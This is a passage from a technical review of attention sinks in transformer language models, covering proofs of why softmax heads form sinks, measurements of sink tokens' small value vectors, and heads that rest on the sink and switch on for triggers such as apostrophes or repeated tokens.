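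The reason is easiest to see when the error is exactly zero. Position 1 then forces $Vb = 0$. When the trigger is at position 2, the head must output the trigger token, whatever its content, so the outputs of $V$ cover the trigger flag and every content direction. When the trigger is at position 3, the output must also contain 0.5 in the flag for ordinary tokens, which adds the last direction. Non-BOS tokens span $n-1$ dimensions, and $V$ must map them to $n-1$ independent outputs, so it can't send any nonzero combination of them to zero.

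At a non-trigger position the output is zero, which means that

$$V \sum_{k \ge 2} A_{ik}\, x_k = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_{k \ge 2} A_{ik}\, x_k = 0 .$$

Every non-BOS token has exactly one of the trigger and ordinary flags set to one. Adding the two flags in the last equation therefore gives $\sum_{k\ge2} A_{ik} = 0$, so all the weight is on BOS.

The proof uses normalization only in its last step. Solving the task requires putting no weight on the other tokens, and because the weights must sum to one, they must all go to BOS. The two flags also put all non-BOS tokens on the same side of a plane, which is one of the geometric conditions in the general result of Súkeník and colleagues.

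### Without normalization, zero weights everywhere

The ReLU construction is short enough to verify by hand. Ran-Milo sets the key, value and output matrices to the identity and chooses the query matrix so that the score from position $i$ to position $k$ is

$$s_{ik} = (\text{trigger flag of } x_i) \times (\text{trigger flag of } x_k + \text{ordinary flag of } x_k).$$

The attention weight is this score, with negative values set to zero, divided by $i-1$. In the example, position 3 has scores of 0, 1 and 1 for the first three tokens, so its weights are 0, ½ and ½, and it outputs the mean of $z$ and $t$. The weights always sum to one at the trigger. At every other position the trigger flag is zero, so the weights and the output are all zero, and the head needs no null token.

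The division by $i-1$ only turns a sum into a mean and does not bring back softmax's normalization. Repeating a text would double a ReLU head's sum but leave the mean unchanged. Ran-Milo notes that the task could ask for the sum instead, without the division, and that a similar scaling would not let softmax avoid a sink.

The third theorem shows that a sink-free solution exists, but it doesn't show that training finds it. A ReLU head could also solve the task while putting some weight on BOS, since the value of BOS can be zero in a ReLU head too. Experiments are needed to determine whether ReLU attention removes sinks in practice.

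### What the theorem guarantees in deeper models

For a stack of layers the guarantee is much weaker, and the proof shows how much. Ran-Milo treats the layers as pure attention with no residual connections or feed-forward networks, so each layer replaces the vectors instead of adding to them. Position 2 sees only BOS and itself. Its share of its own original content in the final output is the product of its self-attention weights over all the layers:

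$$\beta_{22} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} A^{(\ell)}_{22}.$$

If the attention weight from position 2 to BOS is below $1-\varepsilon$ in every layer, this product is at least $\varepsilon^L$. The token at position 2 must then satisfy $\|Vz\| \le 2\eta/\varepsilon^L$, where $V$ is now the product of all the layers' value and output matrices. The rest of the argument is the same.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound on $\|Vz\|$ is $200\eta$ for two layers and $20{,}000\eta$ for four. Each further layer weakens the bound tenfold, so the error at which the theorem starts to apply shrinks exponentially with depth. The contradiction also comes from position 2 alone, so a single high weight from the second token to BOS in one layer would satisfy the theorem. Researchers see much more than this in language models, where most heads have columns of high attention. Ran-Milo acknowledges that the theorem doesn't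 identify which layer has the sink.

### Experiments

Ran-Milo trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens, each a vector of 16 numbers, with content uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Training stopped once the largest error in a batch of 128 sequences fell below 0.01.

In the one-layer softmax model, every non-trigger position put nearly all its attention weight on BOS, averaged over 1,000 test sequences with the trigger at position 8. The weights hardly varied between sequences. When ReLU replaced softmax and nothing else changed, the model solved the task about as accurately, but its weights on BOS stayed near zero.

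The proof's constants are very loose. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 16 tokens, Ran-Milo's argument guarantees only that some content token gets a weight of at least $\varepsilon/T^2$, or about 0.0004. The crushing bound at an error of 0.01 is then about 100, which excludes nothing, because a typical token in the experiment has a length of about 2.3. The sink in these runs therefore appeared at an error far above the range in which this proof would force it. That fits the stronger version by Súkeník and colleagues, although their bound at that error depends on a constant whose size they don't give.

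The deeper models had residual connections and several heads per layer, so the second theorem doesn't formally cover them. All four heads of a two-layer, two-head softmax model showed strong sinks. In a four-layer, four-head softmax model, every layer had at least one head with a sink, but head 3 in layer 4 put almost no weight on BOS, and the model still solved the task. No ReLU model of either size formed a sink. Ran-Milo shows the deeper models' attention maps for individual sequences rather than averages, so these results are mainly illustrative.

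In the toy task of Fesser and colleagues, a head had to output zero for tokens that pointed along a fixed direction and reproduce all others. It could in principle have output zero by mixing several values that canceled, but training produced a sink in every run tested.

### Which assumptions matter

The theorem depends on properties of the attention weights, not on the exponential function. Ran-Milo states that it extends to any attention mechanism whose weights sum to at least some positive constant and do not rise when keys are added. ReLU attention fails the first condition because its weights can all be zero. Evan Miller's proposed softmax with one added to the denominator also fails it, because its weights can all approach zero. Súkeník and colleagues show that their version holds for any nonnegative weights that sum to one, so the second condition isn't essential in that case.

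The target of exactly zero matters more. Súkeník and colleagues distinguish a hard switch, which outputs zero, from a soft one, which may also write something based on the token's own vector. For a soft switch, no theorem rules out that tokens attend to themselves instead of a sink. Weight decay often makes training favor the sink without making it necessary, and the sink's advantage can grow with the length of the text, T. In a task where some tokens copy their predecessor and the rest only need their own vector doubled, the sum of squared weights needed for the sink solution can grow logarithmically with T, while for self-attention it grows linearly. In single blocks that they trained on texts of more than 100 tokens, this sum grew roughly as $T^{0.09}$ for the sink solution and $T^{0.94}$ for self-attention.

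A complete transformer could also cancel one head's unwanted output, using another head in the same layer or the feed-forward network that follows. The layer as a whole could then add nothing even though that head's output is nonzero.

The near-zero value of BOS also follows from how Ran-Milo set up the task. Position 1 must output zero and can attend only to itself, so $Vb$ has to be tiny whether or not a sink forms. Súkeník and colleagues assume the near-zero value, so neither proof explains why a language model, whose heads are not required to output zero at the first position, should shrink the value vector there.

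### Whether language models face such tasks

The proof doesn't show that language modeling contains trigger-conditional tasks. Ran-Milo's evidence for this is that such tasks resemble what the heads in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B do. Ran-Milo also expects the analysis to carry over "almost as-is" to heads that fetch one marked token instead of an average, but leaves a formal description of the whole class of tasks to future work.

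Súkeník and colleagues object to a different step in the proof, which moves tokens from anywhere in a sequence to positions 2 and 3 and assumes their vectors stay the same. In a trained model, a token's vector depends on its position and on the text before it, so the same pair of vectors may never occur at the start. Their own theorem instead relies on geometric conditions that held in the models they examined. This seems a better basis for claims about real networks, though the theorem still assumes that some positions need an output of zero.

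They also counted heads whose attention looks like the pattern in their theorem. In 16% of heads in GPT-2, 13% in Llama 3.1 8B and 21% in Gemma 7B, BOS and the previous token together received at least 60% of the attention, with at least 10% on each. Such heads are common, but the count covers only attention weights, so it can't show that the model would predict worse if those heads wrote something at the positions where they attend mostly to BOS.

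Ran-Milo warns that trying to remove sinks by penalizing attention to BOS or spreading the weight more evenly, while keeping softmax, may damage a head's ability to do nothing, or lead the model to rebuild the sink at another position, head or layer. The theorem supports this warning for heads that have a trigger-conditional job. In the artificial task, no other token could replace BOS as the sink, because BOS is the only token that never has to appear in an average. Ordinary text has more candidates, such as line breaks and punctuation, so a model penalized for attending to BOS could move its sink to one of them and keep the no-op.

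## How small the value vectors of sink tokens are

No one has proved that a sink's value vector must be close to zero in a language model trained on ordinary text, so researchers have had to measure its size.

### Attention weight times vector length

At position $i$, token $j$ adds $A_{ij} v_j$ to the head's output. A token with weight 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a token with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. The first token would dominate an attention map, although the second adds a vector more than five times as long.

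Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this product into a measure. They combine the value matrix, its bias $b_V$ and the output matrix into one transformation,

$$f(x_j) = W_O\,(W_V x_j + b_V),$$

and take $\|A_{ij} f(x_j)\|$ as the size of token $j$'s contribution at position $i$. They applied it to BERT-base on 992 of the Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues had used, with an average of 122 tokens each. In the average head, the standard deviation of $\|f(x_j)\|$ is 22% of its mean. In the head where the lengths vary most, the longest vector is 13 times as long as the shortest.

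Judged by attention weights, [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation dominate, as Clark and colleagues had found. Judged by weight times length, these tokens generally contribute little. The reason is that the vector tends to be shorter where the weight is larger:

| Token | Rank correlation between weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

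The small gradients that Clark and colleagues found for [SEP] could also have come from a long value vector pointing in a direction that barely affects the output. Kobayashi and colleagues show that short vectors are at least a large part of the reason. Their comparison of weighted lengths between token types shows that [SEP] contributes little. The correlations alone would not show this, because they would be the same if every [SEP] vector were ten times as long.

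The shortening happens mostly inside the head. The length of the input vectors $x_j$ varies by only 12% around its mean, so most of the variation in $\|f(x_j)\|$ must come from the value and output matrices.

BERT also gives common words shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length is 0.75, or 0.69 without special tokens, full stops and commas. The short vectors of sinks may therefore be an extreme case of a general tendency to take little from tokens that carry little information. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though, because the trade-off between weight and length is strongest for [SEP], which is only the 28th most common token in BERT's training data, while full stops and commas are second and third.

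Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on translation. They trained German-to-English models and used attention to guess which German word corresponds to each English word. In the best layer, choosing the word with the largest weighted length instead of the largest attention weight lowered the alignment error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%. Part of the improvement came from the end-of-sentence token, which drew heavy attention but had short vectors.

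### Delimiters in BERT and background patches in images

Bondarenko and colleagues found the same tokens by looking at activation outliers, which they defined as values more than six standard deviations from the mean. In a BERT-base model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they recorded outliers in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11. Over 97% were at [SEP], full stops and commas, and all were in a few of the 768 dimensions.

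They chose head 3 because each of the 12 heads handles a consecutive block of 64 numbers, and the dimension with the most outliers falls in that head's block. The link is loose, since BERT's query, key and value matrices mix all 768 numbers before the split into heads. But the head behaves as the no-op hypothesis predicts. In some plotted examples, it puts nearly all its weight on delimiters with small value vectors, so their product is small. In others, it also gives some weight to ordinary words and writes a partial update. The plots illustrate the pattern, but each covers a single input in one head, so they don't show how common it is.

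Bondarenko and colleagues found something similar in a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, trained to classify photographs. Most outliers were on uninformative patches, such as background, and a head in the next layer gave most of its attention to the same patches. The values of these patches were distinctly smaller than those of other patches, but not as close to zero as in BERT, so a head that attends mostly to them still adds something to its output. They suggest that the model may have been too small, or its training too short, for the values to get closer to zero.

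### Llama, and OLMo during training

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call the shortness of sink tokens' value vectors a value-state drain. They measured value vectors after the output matrix, as Kobayashi and colleagues did. In Llama 3.1 8B, on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the BOS token's value vectors were on average much shorter than those of other tokens across all layers and heads. The same pattern held on 128 Wikipedia passages of only eight tokens each.

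In one head of the first layer, the value vector of BOS was already near zero. Full stops had shorter value vectors than words there, but not as short as BOS's. No token has received information from any other at that point, so the model must have learned this for the BOS token itself. In later layers, the short values can't come from short inputs, because the residual vector of BOS is far longer than those of other tokens through most of the network. The normalization step before attention removes most of that difference in length, and the value and output matrices then map the normalized vector almost to zero.

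To see when this develops, Guo and colleagues used OLMo-7B, which has published checkpoints from throughout its training. They examined layer 24 every 500 steps up to step 10,000 and at wider intervals up to step 449,000. On the same two sentences, the combined attention to the first token and the full stops rose quickly and then stayed between 0.9 and 1. The value vectors of all tokens shrank at first, but those of the sinks became much shorter than the rest between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Over the same period, the first token's lead in attention logits grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Because the attention weights were already near their maximum, it is easier to see the two changes happening together in the logits than in the weights.

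Guo and colleagues treated the two most-attended tokens in each of the 128 passages as sinks, but only the first token had a much shorter value vector than the others. The other sink may often have been an ordinary word, since an eight-token passage may not contain a delimiter.

### Which token to measure

The first token is not always the right place to look. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, gave the same exam question to several models and plotted attention weights and value lengths for the same head in layer 26:

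| Model | Where the sink is |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | First token |
| Qwen2.5-14B | First token |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Second token |
| Llama 2 7B | Two tokens |
| OLMo 2 7B | Two tokens |

In the models with two sinks, the head splits its attention weight between them once the second one appears. For the same input, the second sink is a different token in Llama 2 than in OLMo 2. The sink tokens had the shortest value vectors in the plots, so the no-op reading fits wherever the sink is. But a study that measured only the first token would miss the sink in Qwen2.5-7B.

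Guo and colleagues guess that Llama 3.1 has one sink, while Llama 2 and OLMo have two, because it was trained on more code. Delimiters carry a lot of meaning in code, so a model that has seen more of it would be less likely to treat them as empty. Llama 3.1's training data included about 2.6 trillion tokens of code, compared with about 411 billion for OLMo and at most 160 billion for Llama 2. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation by varying the amount of code.

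### Why training might shrink the vector

Guo and colleagues derive the shrinkage in a toy model with a vocabulary of 64 characters. A few of these characters are triggers, and after a trigger the model must copy the character that came before it. After any other character, the next one depends only on the current one, so the feed-forward layer can predict it alone. The attention head is useful only at triggers and should add nothing to the output elsewhere.

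In their simplified version, the head's output is added directly to the scores from which the model computes its predictions. Let $\alpha$ be BOS's lead in attention logits at non-trigger positions, $\beta$ its value vector, $M_k$ the number of times character $k$ occurs in the text, $M$ the total, and $\xi_k u_k$ the value vector of character $k$, where $u_k$ has a one in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The output at a non-trigger position is

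$$o = \frac{e^{\alpha}\beta + \sum_k M_k \xi_k u_k}{e^{\alpha} + M}.$$

If $\alpha$ is held fixed, training moves $\beta$ towards

$$\beta^{*} = c\,\mathbf{1} - e^{-\alpha}\sum_k M_k \xi_k u_k ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones and $c$ is a constant. Substituting this into the first formula shows that the second part of $\beta^{*}$ exactly cancels what leaks in from the other characters. The output is then a multiple of $\mathbf{1}$, which raises every character's score equally and so changes no prediction. As $\alpha$ grows, the second part vanishes and $c$ approaches the average of the numbers that $\beta$ started with. If these were random, the remaining vector is typically about $1/\sqrt{64}$, or one eighth, as long as the initial one.

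A short value vector also increases attention, because $\alpha$ grows like half the logarithm of training time when $\beta$ is small and constant. High attention in turn shortens the value vector, and Guo and colleagues call this two-way effect mutual reinforcement. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues doubt that it is the whole explanation, because some heads in OLMo 2 went from mostly dormant to active during training, which should be unlikely if the reinforcement continues.

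The formula for $\beta^{*}$ may also help explain why the first token's value vector in Llama points slightly against the others, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone say existing theories do not explain. In the toy model, the part of $\beta^{*}$ that affects predictions points against the mixture of other values because it cancels the leak. One fixed vector can do this at every position only because the theorem assumes the same character counts throughout. In real text, it could cancel only the average leak.

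Even in the toy model, the BOS value doesn't always end up near zero. When Guo and colleagues trained the simplified model without an extra matrix applied to $\beta$, the BOS value became what they call a "non-negligible bias term."

### The sink's share of the output

None of these measurements yields a simple ratio for Llama, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone's results allow a rough estimate. They compute each token's contribution by projecting its weighted value vector onto the layer's output $o_i$:

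$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos\big(o_i, f(x_j)\big).$$

Summed over all tokens and heads, these contributions equal one, and a token that works against the output has a negative contribution. On educational web pages, the first token's averages were:

| Model | Attention weight | Weight times length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.632 | 0.147 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.708 | 0.159 | 0.142 |

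Their figures for a 3B model are identical to those for the 8B model in all three columns, which is probably a copying error.

If the middle column is the first token's share of the total weighted length and all heads are alike, then a weight of 0.708 and a share of 0.159 imply that the first token's value vector is about 8% as long as the others. For the 1B model, the same calculation gives about 10%. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates because heads differ, but they suggest that the sink's value vector is small, though not negligible.

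If the sink's value vector is 8% as long as an ordinary one, the sink contributes more to the head's output than all other tokens combined once its attention weight exceeds about 0.93. At a weight of 0.99, the sink adds a vector of length 0.08 (in units of an ordinary value vector), and all other tokens together add at most 0.01. The head's output is then small, but most of it comes from the sink.

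Cunningham and Muça Cirone say that taking direction into account lowers the first token's share further, which holds for the 8B model but not for the 1B model, where the share rises from 0.147 to 0.243. Either way, the attention weight poorly predicts what the first token contributes. In Llama 3.1 8B, it explains only 8% of the variation in that token's contribution, compared with 45% for other tokens.

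They also tested the measures by intervention. In four models, they ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and measured the change in perplexity, leaving the sinks intact throughout. Weight times length identified the important tokens better than weight alone, and adding direction improved the ranking further. These results support using Kobayashi and colleagues' measure to correct attention maps, but they also show that it leaves out direction, which matters because long vectors can cancel each other.

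### Before or after the output matrix

Bondarenko et al. and Sandoval-Segura et al. measured value vectors before the output matrix $W_O$, while Kobayashi et al., Guo et al., and Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured them after it. Fesser et al. use the vectors before $W_O$ when they analyze a single head and the vectors after $W_O$ when they discuss updates to the residual stream.

Measuring value vectors after $W_O$ is a safer way to tell whether a head does nothing. Suppose a sink's value vector is $(1, 0)$ and an ordinary token's is $(0, 10)$. If we multiply the first row of $W_V$ by 10 and divide the first column of $W_O$ by 10, the head's output doesn't change, but the sink's value vector becomes $(10, 0)$, the same length as the ordinary token's. A ratio measured before $W_O$ thus depends partly on how scale is split between the two matrices. Training is unlikely to produce such a lopsided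 split, because weight decay penalizes it, so measurements made before $W_O$ are still informative.

*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* supports comparing the length of the sink's value vector with the typical length in the same head. This 2026 study found that the value vectors of non-sink tokens have similar lengths within a head, so it treats those lengths as constant and models the first token separately. An average over the whole model is less useful because it would blur differences between layers. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that the first token matters in early layers but not in later ones.

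A sink's value vector can also be short relative to those of other tokens without being short relative to the residual stream. If a head's ordinary value vectors are very large, one 8% as long could still change the stream noticeably. Conversely, if a head's value vectors are all tiny, the sink's may look unremarkable even though the head never writes much.

### Short vectors that still have an effect

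By the triangle inequality, the length of a head's output can't exceed the weighted average of the value lengths:

$$\|o_i\| \le \sum_j A_{ij}\,\|v_j\| .$$

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this inequality to argue that attention to short value vectors is approximately a no-op in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing from left to right. The inequality guarantees a short output, but a short output can still affect the model's predictions.

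One possibility is that it acts as a constant bias. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that the normalization before attention turns the residual vectors of tokens with extreme activations into nearly the same vector, whatever the tokens were. A head's sink value $v_s$ is then almost the same in every text. Rearranging the gate formula for a sink weight $a$ gives

$$o_i = v_s + (1-a)\,(\bar v_i - v_s),$$

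where $\bar v_i$ is the average over the other tokens. The head always adds $v_s$, and the gate controls only how far the output moves away from it. Later layers can adjust to a constant, so the head could tell the model nothing about the text and still write a vector of some length. Kobayashi and colleagues leave BERT's own output bias out of their measure because a fixed vector says nothing about the interaction between tokens. But a model trained with that constant in place may fail when someone removes it, which would make zeroing the sink's value look more harmful than the loss of any information would explain.

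Small outputs from many heads can also add up. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each layer. If each adds a vector of length 0.1, the sum has a length of about 0.57 when the directions are unrelated and 3.2 when they are all the same. Measuring each head separately can't distinguish these cases, and neither can averaging value lengths across heads, as *One Token Is Enough* does. The whole-layer version of Kobayashi and colleagues' measure can, because it adds up a token's contributions from all heads before taking the length.

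The direction of a value vector matters too, because the loss may be much more sensitive to changes along some directions than others. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, argue that this is true of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video, audio and text. Its sink tokens have short value vectors, but a few entries in them stand out from the rest. Removing single heads had different effects even when the heads paid similar attention to the sink. On a test of whether sounds mislead the model about what it sees, removing a head with a sink score of 0.78 lowered accuracy by 3.4%, while removing one with a score of 0.76 raised it by 0.9%.

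This shows that a high sink score doesn't make a head redundant, but it is weak evidence about the sink's value vector, because removing a head also removes what it writes when it attends to other tokens. A more relevant experiment rotated the head outputs at other positions towards the direction of the sink's value while keeping their length. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points on all three parts of the test. This suggests that the direction carries something useful, though gains this small could be chance.

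## Heads that rest on the sink and switch on for particular inputs

The third claim of the no-op hypothesis is that the same head is dormant at some positions and active at others. The early evidence, from head 8-10 in BERT, consisted only of example attention maps.

An attention map alone is not convincing evidence that a head rests on the sink and switches on for particular inputs. The head should also write little where it attends to the sink, and removing it should hurt the model's predictions only where it is active. Researchers have shown all of this in a toy model and parts of it in several heads of real language models.

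### Three triggers in a toy task

Guo and colleagues started with Bigram-Backcopy, the toy task they also used to explain why a sink's value vector shrinks. Its three trigger characters are "t", "e" and the space. After a trigger, the next character repeats the one before the trigger, so "h" then "e" is followed by another "h". After any other character, the next one is drawn from probabilities estimated from a small collection of Shakespeare's writing.

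They trained a transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward layer until its predictions were nearly optimal. At triggers, the head attended to the previous character. At other characters it mostly attended to BOS, which had the shortest value vector. Guo and colleagues then set the output of each component to zero in turn:

| Component set to zero | Predictions after ordinary characters | Predictions after triggers |
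|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Unaffected | Worse than random guessing |
| Feed-forward layer | Close to random guessing | Much better than random guessing |

The head does all the copying and has no meaningful effect elsewhere. This is the clearest example of a switching head because the task determines exactly where the head is needed.

On some texts, ordinary characters attend to a trigger character instead of BOS, and when Guo and colleagues trained the model without BOS, triggers and delimiters became the sinks. The character after a trigger repeats the character before the trigger, so two triggers are never adjacent unless the text begins with one. The head therefore almost never has to copy a trigger. This lets triggers act as sinks, because their value vectors can be near zero without hurting the model's predictions.

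### A head that is active on code

Guo and colleagues then looked for the same behavior in Llama 2 7B, which has 1,024 heads. Their main example is head 25 in layer 16, counting from zero. They drew three random samples from each of the GitHub and Wikipedia parts of RedPajama, an open collection of training text. On the Wikipedia samples, the head's attention concentrated on the first token. On the GitHub samples, it attended to many places in the code.

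They also set the head's value vectors to zero and measured the change in the model's loss. The loss rose significantly on GitHub text but barely changed on Wikipedia text. They show the sizes of these changes only in a plot.

Measuring value vectors can't rule out that a short output still affects predictions. Zeroing the head tests this, because it removes whatever the head writes while it rests on the sink. The loss on Wikipedia hardly changed, so the model doesn't need that output for prose, whatever its length. Guo and colleagues don't report the lengths of this head's value vectors.

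However, "code" is too broad a category to identify the head's trigger. A GitHub file differs from an encyclopedia article in its indentation, brackets and how often names recur, and the head could be responding to any of these. A head that copied repeated names, for example, would look active on code. The loss is also an average over many positions, so the head may rest at most positions in a code file and matter a great deal at a few.

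Guo and colleagues say they focused on head 25 because the conditions that activate it are easy to interpret. They show two more heads from the same layer that are harder to explain. Head 28 does the opposite of head 25, resting more on GitHub text and less on Wikipedia, so code does not activate every head. Head 20 rests on some inputs and is active on others, with no visible difference between the two sources.

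Attention maps can also mislead because Llama 2 often has a second sink on the first delimiter. A head that attends to a bracket in a code file could be using information from the bracket or doing nothing. Fu and colleagues suggest identifying sinks by their high attention and short value vectors, which would help separate these cases.

### The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B

Ran-Milo modeled the trigger-conditional task on Llama's head 25 and on a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues discovered the Gemma head and described it in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024). It has a much more precise trigger than the Llama head, attending to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and to BOS otherwise. For example, Gemma splits "I'm" into "I", the apostrophe and "m". The "m" attends to the apostrophe, and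 the other two tokens attend to BOS.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) returned to this head as part of their argument that sinks limit how much information tokens exchange. On a short greeting containing "I've" and "you're", they found that BOS had the shortest value vector and the apostrophes had the longest. So the head's output is large when there is an apostrophe to attend to and very small otherwise. They compared the head to an if-else statement and described attending to BOS as an "approximate no-op".

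*Round and Round We Go!* reports attention logits of about 2 for BOS, about 7 for an apostrophe directly before the current token, and between 0 and −12 for all other tokens. Suppose a position sees BOS and 17 other tokens, each of the 17 with a logit of −5. BOS then gets 98.5% of the weight, and the gate is 1.5% open. If one of the 17 is instead an apostrophe directly before the position, the apostrophe gets 99.3% of the weight and BOS gets 0.7%. The head's behavior is close to the hard switch that Súkeník and colleagues analyze.

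Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues call the head a real-world example of the Bigram-Backcopy task. The resemblance is close, but in the toy task the current character triggers the head to copy the one before it, while in Gemma the previous token is both the trigger and the token to copy. Because the head is in the first layer, no earlier head could have passed information about the previous token to the current position. The token "m" therefore produces the same kind of query whether or not an apostrophe comes before it, so the difference in attention must come from the apostrophe's key.

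Neither paper reports how removing the apostrophe head changes Gemma's predictions. The head's trigger is known and its value vectors have been measured, but of the two heads, only Llama's head 25 has a measured effect on the loss.

### Induction heads with nothing to copy

Induction heads, the best-studied heads in language models, switch on when the current token has appeared earlier in the context. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises the probability that that token comes next. If the current token has not appeared before, the head has nothing to copy.

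In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Li, Benna and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. During the first copy, head 1 in layer 5 attended mostly to BOS. During the second, it attended mostly to the token that had followed the current token in the first copy. This is a cleaner comparison than code against prose because, apart from position, the two halves differ only in that the second repeats the first.

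*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) measured the same switch in more heads and larger models. On ordinary text, three induction heads in GPT-2 small put 79% to 97% of their attention on BOS. On repeated random tokens, induction heads put 84% to 93% of their attention on the matching token during the second copy.

To compare all heads at once, Li subtracted from each attention matrix the part that sends everything to the first token. Li then computed how strongly the remainder could amplify differences between positions when applied repeatedly. The result is about 1 for a head that attends only to BOS. In GPT-2's induction heads it rose from between 1.0 and 1.6 on ordinary text to between 2.0 and 2.8 on repeated tokens. Li compared each value with shuffled versions of the same matrix, to check that the increase did not just reflect a sharper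 or flatter spread of weights. Across heads, the increase correlated with how strongly a head behaves like an induction head:

| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.43 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 |

The pattern appears in all three models but is much weaker in the largest. Li's measure also uses only attention weights, so it can't show that these heads write little while they attend to BOS.

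Heads whose function always applies behave differently. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small attends to the previous token almost regardless of what it is. Repeated tokens did not make such heads more active, because they were already active. The no-op hypothesis predicts this contrast, since a head that has output to write at every position does not need a sink.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how well a simple on-off rule describes an induction head in small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. His results appear as a comment in Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. He replaced the head's attention scores with a hand-written rule under which the head attends to the first token and to exact matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss that the model incurs without the head. Adding a rule for longer matches,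 where the last two tokens have both appeared before in the same order, recovered another 10%. For a head that always attends to the previous token, a hand-written rule recovered 99%.

The on-off description captures most of what an induction head does but misses about a quarter. Some of that quarter may come from partial matches, where the head is only partly on, since these heads also copy tokens with similar meanings. The test replaces the whole attention pattern at once, so it can't show how much of the 65% depends on the head resting on the first token.

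Researchers reported most of these heads because their behavior was easy to describe. A circuit study instead selects heads by tracing the components a model uses for one task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identified the heads that a language model uses to continue a list of sums whose answers are all one too high. Many of them attend to BOS, mostly at positions that have no causal effect on the task. This is useful evidence because the study chose the heads for their role in the arithmetic, not for their sinks. But it relies on looking at attention maps, and it interprets the attention to BOS as resting without testing what the heads write there.

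The documented cases are a handful of heads in models with hundreds or thousands. Hand-picking also favors heads with clear triggers, so we can't tell from these examples what fraction of the heads that attend to the sink have a trigger.

### The sink as a fixed threshold

By the gate formula, a head with a null sink opens as $\ln D$, the log-sum-exp of the other tokens' logits, rises relative to the sink's logit $s$. If $s$ is the same for every query, only the other tokens' logits can open the gate, and $s$ acts as a fixed threshold.

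Guo and colleagues found that sink logits are nearly constant in OLMo-7B. They added one random token to the end of the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and repeated this with 128 different tokens. For every head in layer 24, they recorded the logits between the last token's query and the keys of all the tokens. The logits for the first token and the full stops, which are the sinks in this text, varied much less than the others.

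The apostrophe head shows how a model can build such a threshold. Gemma uses rotary position encodings, which divide queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly and can pick out the previous token, while others rotate so slowly that distance hardly matters. In one slow pair, all tokens except BOS have nearly the same query, about (−4.1, 11.3). Their keys are also nearly identical, about (11.2, −3.5), while the key of BOS is about (−2.5, 1.3). Since Gemma's queries and keys have 256 numbers, the dot products have to be divided by $\sqrt{256}=16$ to give this pair's contribution to the logits:

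$$\frac{(-4.1,\ 11.3)\cdot(-2.5,\ 1.3)}{16}\approx 1.6, \qquad \frac{(-4.1,\ 11.3)\cdot(11.2,\ -3.5)}{16}\approx -5.3 .$$

Every query therefore gives BOS a lead of about 7 over every ordinary token before the other pairs contribute. For an apostrophe directly before the current token, the other pairs add enough to overcome this lead and put the apostrophe about 5 ahead of BOS.

The threshold also stays nearly constant over long distances. This pair rotates by only about 0.0002 radians per token, or roughly a quarter of a circle over Gemma's 8,000-token context. If we apply this rotation to the published vectors, the pair's contribution to the BOS logit rises from 1.6 to about 2.1, then falls to about 1.3 at 8,000 tokens.

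On long texts, irrelevant tokens can together overcome a fixed threshold. If BOS has a logit of 2 and every other token has a logit of −5, about 1,100 other tokens are enough to take half the attention. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues note more generally that such mechanisms eventually disperse as the context grows. Lower logits on the irrelevant tokens would delay this considerably.

The behavior of induction heads is also consistent with a fixed threshold. If the current token has not appeared before, no key matches the query, so $\ln D$ is low and most of the attention weight goes to the sink. If it has, the key of the token after the earlier occurrence scores high and that token gets most of the weight. The head needs no advance signal that the text is about to repeat.

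In Llama-3-8B, the threshold depends on a few entries of the residual stream. When Li fixed the three entries with the most extreme values, either at zero or at a typical value, throughout the network, average attention to BOS fell from 0.675 to 0.049. Attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed, so the freed weight must have spread over the rest of the text. Fixing three random entries had almost no effect. The same experiment on GPT-2 small and Pythia-410m left their sinks in place, so these models must build the threshold in another way. Li used only eight texts, and predictions became much worse in all three models, so this is evidence about where the threshold comes from, not about what the heads gain from it.

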